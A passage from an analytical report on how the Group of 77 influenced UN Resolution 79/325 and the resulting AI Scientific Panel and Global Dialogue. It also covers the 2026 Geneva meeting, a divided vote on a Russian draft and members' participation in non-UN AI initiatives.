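| Capacity-building | A central purpose of both bodies | A detailed agenda item, and encouragement to UN agencies to help within existing resources | Partly won |
| Openness about funding | Full disclosure to all member states | Donors' voluntary contributions are public | Won |
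| High-level review | None | The Assembly "may" decide on the bodies' continuation during the Compact's review, in its session starting in September 2027 | Partly won |

The verdict on the Dialogue's outcome is the most debatable. In most years the Dialogue produces no joint position, only a co-chairs' summary that is non-binding and needs no one's agreement. However, the consultations on common understandings are intergovernmental, and the co-chairs only have to take other stakeholders' contributions into account. These consultations are a small, one-off version of the governmental track that the Group had wanted every year.

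The resolution has plenty of language on capacity-building but no budget for it. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, note that the UN's digital technology office, which is central to running both bodies, has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. They worry that rich sponsors, especially technology companies, could use donations to gain political influence. The Assembly explicitly invited the private sector to contribute, so the Group's one clear win, public disclosure of contributions, matters more than it might seem. Disclosure would show who was paying, even if it could not stop a donor from gaining influence.

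### How much of this was the Group's doing?

Delegations negotiated mostly in private, so nobody outside can say for certain who proposed which sentence. In their June letter, the co-facilitators credit Rev2 to "edits proposed by Member States" and to their own compromises, without naming a country or group. The remaining evidence is the order of events, which makes a quite persuasive case that the Group influenced the text on capacity-building. The agenda had two words on the subject on 4 June, the Group was refusing its support by 17 June, and a full passage appeared on 24 June. Kenya, as the Group's negotiator, could withhold the support of well over a hundred states from a text that everybody wanted to adopt by consensus.

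Even here, the Group was partly recovering earlier language. The May 2024 draft of the Compact already referred to using existing mechanisms to support capacity-building, "bridge the AI divide and facilitate access to AI applications", and the 2025 passage is very similar. The Group seems to have used much of its leverage to get states to repeat a promise.

The evidence of the Group's influence is weaker for the clause on states' nominations. The clause was dropped in July and restored in August, and the Group later listed nominations among its priorities. But Iran, speaking for itself, said that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, writes that others quietly shared this view. Any of these states could have broken the silence in July.

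Similarly, the selection committee disappeared from the text twice after the Group had rejected it, but the idea for the secretary-general's list that replaced it did not come from the Group. Rev2 was much shorter than Rev1, and the co-facilitators may only have wanted a procedure simple enough for everyone to accept. The elements paper had proposed regional balance on the Panel two weeks before the Group's March statement, so the provision's inclusion in the resolution shows agreement more than influence.

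Other negotiators could claim at least as much influence. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark said on behalf of the European Union that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder character, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The final text includes both. The EU's preferences prevailed in the design of the two bodies, while the Group's are most visible in the topics the bodies are meant to discuss.

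In one respect, though, the process followed the Group's principle that states should lead, because governments negotiated the multistakeholder Dialogue among themselves after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Rahimi-Midani counts two meetings with these groups in eight months, each lasting a couple of hours. The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, also lists two, on 18 February and 2 April, along with three weeks for written submissions.

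### Who chose the forty scientists

In February 2025 the Group wanted states to elect the Panel's leaders. By August states had kept two smaller powers, nominating candidates and confirming the secretary-general's list. The United Nations reported more than 2,600 candidates, whom the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed. UN officials, whom no state had elected, therefore did the screening that a selection committee would have done.

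The secretary-general announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists nominees from a wide range of countries, including Iran, Israel, Nigeria, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Two were from the United States.

On 12 February the United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay, a member of the Group, joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia, also a member, abstained, as did Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in The Republic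 that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77, supported the secretary-general's list, praised its geographical spread and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The Group had been asking for elections a year earlier, but this was not quite a reversal, because the vote the United States requested was a way to register opposition to the Panel and offered no choice between candidates. Ukraine, for example, supported having a Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could only abstain on the whole list.

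Once the Panel existed, states had little formal control over how it worked. At the February meeting, Britain urged the Panel's members to agree "between themselves" how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. In the IPCC, governments adopt such rules. The Panel's co-chairs first appeared before the Assembly on 19 June 2026, when, according to a UN transcript, delegations were invited to "ask the difficult questions". Delegations could question the scientists and give their views, but Resolution 79/325 gave them no power to approve or amend the report due in Geneva the following month.

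## Has the Group held together since the institutions began work?

The Group kept a common position through the first Dialogue, in July 2026. In November its members split over a Russian resolution on AI, and throughout the year many of them took part in AI initiatives outside the UN.

### What the Group asked for, and what Geneva provided

Preparations for the Dialogue began in New York on 13 January. The G77 asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" and said that an intergovernmental focus should shape the Dialogue's format, location and participation. In part, the Group was trying to reopen decisions on format and location that states had made the previous August, mostly against its wishes.

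By 8 April the G77 was working within the agreed format. It told the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, that their plan was in line with Resolution 79/325. Most of its requests were practical. It wanted travel support for delegates from developing countries, more time for ministers, and no overlapping sessions. It also asked for discussions of the accountability of technology companies, the energy, water and minerals that data centres use, and the effect of sanctions on developing countries' ability to build AI.

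The Group did not raise the separate tracks it had demanded in 2025, and even asked whether governments and companies would have a chance to meet and arrange partnerships or pledges.

The co-chairs met only some of these requests. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours on the first morning and the multistakeholder plenary one. More than 60 ministers came, so each would have had less than two minutes if all had spoken in the governments' session. In the afternoon, the discussion of AI's opportunities ran at the same time as the one on bridging AI divides, the kind of overlap the Group had wanted to avoid. Governments did not have the thematic discussions to themselves either, since the co-chairs had invited both states and stakeholders to apply to lead them, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.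 On travel, the United Nations did set up a participation-support scheme for Geneva.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with more than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Estimates of attendance range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some accounts describe the United States as absent, but only its senior officials were.

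Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped that the Geneva meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, presumably referring to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, as Resolution 79/325 had prescribed. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that such a summary carries less political weight than a negotiated text. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under one, they said that countries need capacity as well as access to AI, and under another, that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. Both points are close to the Group's own, which is good evidence that the co-chairs listened to it, but the summary does not commit anybody to paying for what the Group wants.

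Tanner and colleagues report that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others put safety first. This is unlikely to be just a difference between rich and poor countries, because *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. If companies, academics and civil society had an equal say over the agenda, safety might well come first. The Group's insistence on state leadership therefore affects which problems get attention.

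### The joint statement and its critics

In its Geneva speech, the G77 said "We have built the architecture" and named implementation as the next challenge. It wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses. It also wanted financing built into AI governance. It proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, money, technology and partnerships. The Dialogue, a two-day meeting without a budget, could do little to widen that access.

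The speech does not mention companies, even though the Group had asked in April for a discussion of their accountability. It repeats the complaint about concentrated control. According to figures that Tanner and colleagues cite from the Panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The rest of the Group shares the remaining 10 per cent or so with Europe, Japan and all other countries. For the Group's other members, China is a possible supplier as much as a fellow claimant, so their interests and China's may not always match.

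Members also differ on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, notes that the Group's speech does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay delivered that speech as chair, but its own national statement called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". It is unclear whether Uruguay tried to get that phrase into the joint text. A Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which China and Zambia lead at the UN, also omitted human rights from its statement.

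Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcomed the breadth of the consultations but objected that the Dialogue treated more access to AI as desirable in itself, an assumption the Group shares. They argue that it did not address who profits from AI or whether AI works well in development projects. They also found that speakers discussed the concentration of power and other harms without saying which companies or governments were responsible, and hardly mentioned domestic surveillance or the use of AI in war. They want the UN to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to create a formal way to bring evidence from affected communities into the Dialogue.

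Aneja and Gupta's first objection seems too strong as a reply to the Group, which asks for the capacity to adapt and regulate AI as well as use it. A health ministry with no technical staff cannot easily judge whether a diagnostic system works, so capacity-building could help with the scepticism they recommend. Their complaint about responsibility is harder to answer, because the Group itself dropped the subject of companies between April and July.

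The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance had set out their own demands three days before the session. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they called for investment in public computing power for the whole world and an end to "corporate impunity". They also wanted AI cooperation to follow the climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but rich countries have greater ones. These demands overlap with the Group's wish for money and technology on favourable terms. But the Group speaks for the South's governments, not for all its people, and the demands go much further than its own on companies.

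Members also go beyond the joint position when they speak alone. At the General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The Group's July speech does not mention pacing. Pakistan's position is compatible with the speech, but other members may see a slowdown differently. A country with its own AI industry would have more to lose, and one still waiting for access might fear a longer wait.

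### The vote on Russia's draft

The hardest test of the Group's unity came in late November 2026, when Russia, which is not a member, put a draft resolution about the Panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

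Much of the Russian draft resolution resembles the Group's speeches. It affirms the UN's central coordinating role in global discussion of AI and stresses technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the digital divide, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). It covers only non-military AI. It also includes a clause on respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, which goes further than the Group did in Geneva. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

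Most of the reported objections concerned procedure. Resolution 79/325 left any joint conclusions until the second Dialogue and the Compact's review, whereas Russia wanted governments to take stock after the first year. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions had taken place. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. During the negotiations, some states had accused Russia of creating a parallel process and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary.

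The United States also objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies. It probably meant open-source AI, since Russia had faced complaints about giving that too much attention. Russia replied that it was not duplicating any process and had removed the most contentious passages.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that some states opposed the text because they did not want it to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. This may be true of some opponents, but it does not fit Zambia, which abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Zambia had helped run the negotiation of the Compact and works with China on capacity-building, so it is not indifferent to development. Its abstention also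 suggests that the Group's April request for travel support remains unresolved.

Other members took clearer sides. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting the rules for it. Paraguay voted against the draft, as it had against the Panel's membership in February.

The vote totals show that the split was large. Russia, Belarus and Mexico, which are not members, cast three of the 79 votes in favour, so at most 76 of the Group's roughly 133 voting members can have supported the draft. At least 57 must have voted against it, abstained or stayed away. The committee also approved a draft on trade and development, a subject on which the Group is far more used to agreeing, by 134 votes to 3. Argentina was the only Group member among the three.

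A government could believe that the UN should lead on AI and still object to what Russia was asking and when, so the vote does not show that 57 members have turned away from the UN. Zambia wanted more money for the UN's Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates they had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Even Ireland's objection was that the draft pre-empted another UN process.

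Russia's sponsorship probably reduced support for the draft too. Many governments have been reluctant to side with Moscow since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia had only four co-sponsors. The vote does not show how much support was lost for this reason and how much because of the procedural objections. A vote on a similar draft from the Group itself would be a much better test of its unity.

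The vote does count against the idea that members will act as a bloc whenever a text repeats their demands. It also helps governments that never wanted the UN to lead on AI. All UN members accepted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, but only 41 per cent supported this follow-up, so those governments can now say that most members declined to endorse a text giving the UN a central role.

### Members in other forums

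Some of the Group's members have their own AI summits, such as India's AI Impact Summit and the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in Barbados. Members have also joined initiatives led by rich countries. In June 2026, France involved Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in the G7 summit at Évian, where leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. Kenya had been the Group's AI negotiator a year earlier.

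Later that month Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Costa Rica had helped draft Resolution 79/325, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Dialogue in Geneva.

Outside the Group, members have also accepted a larger role for companies than they do in its statements. In July President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the head of the software company Salesforce and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Tanner and colleagues list the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo among the commission's roughly 44 members, alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Its priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline. The Group could reply that such a body does not make decisions for states,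 so companies can sit on it without taking over governments' role.

China poses the clearest challenge to the Group's preference for the UN. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Even if every signatory belonged to the Group, they would make up only a little over a fifth of it, so most members have not signed.

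In May the Group said that it rejected approaches that bypass multilateral bodies. By the end of July its members had joined an American partnership and a Chinese organisation, neither of them part of the UN. These memberships do not necessarily contradict the Group's position, because it has never asked its members to work only through the UN, and its foreign ministers accept that smaller groups can complement it.

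Whether a forum complements the UN depends on what it does. India's summit has at least some connection with the Dialogue. MAP-AI, a network of civil society groups, academics and companies, sent submissions to the Dialogue during and after the summit, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. China's Group of Friends works inside the UN.

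Pax Silica has no comparable link, but it deals mainly with supply chains and offers funding, which the Dialogue does not. In July the US State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service. Panama can take part in the pilot without giving up the place the UN has offered it in a discussion. It is hard to call this a betrayal of the Group's position, since the Group itself says that developing countries need money and technology.

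The reply is weaker for the World AI Cooperation Organization. In September 2025 China had said, in its own name, that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The organisation would fit that position well enough if it trained officials or shared computing power. But if it writes standards or settles policy among its members, it will be doing work that the Group wants the UN to do, and most of the Group's members do not belong to it.
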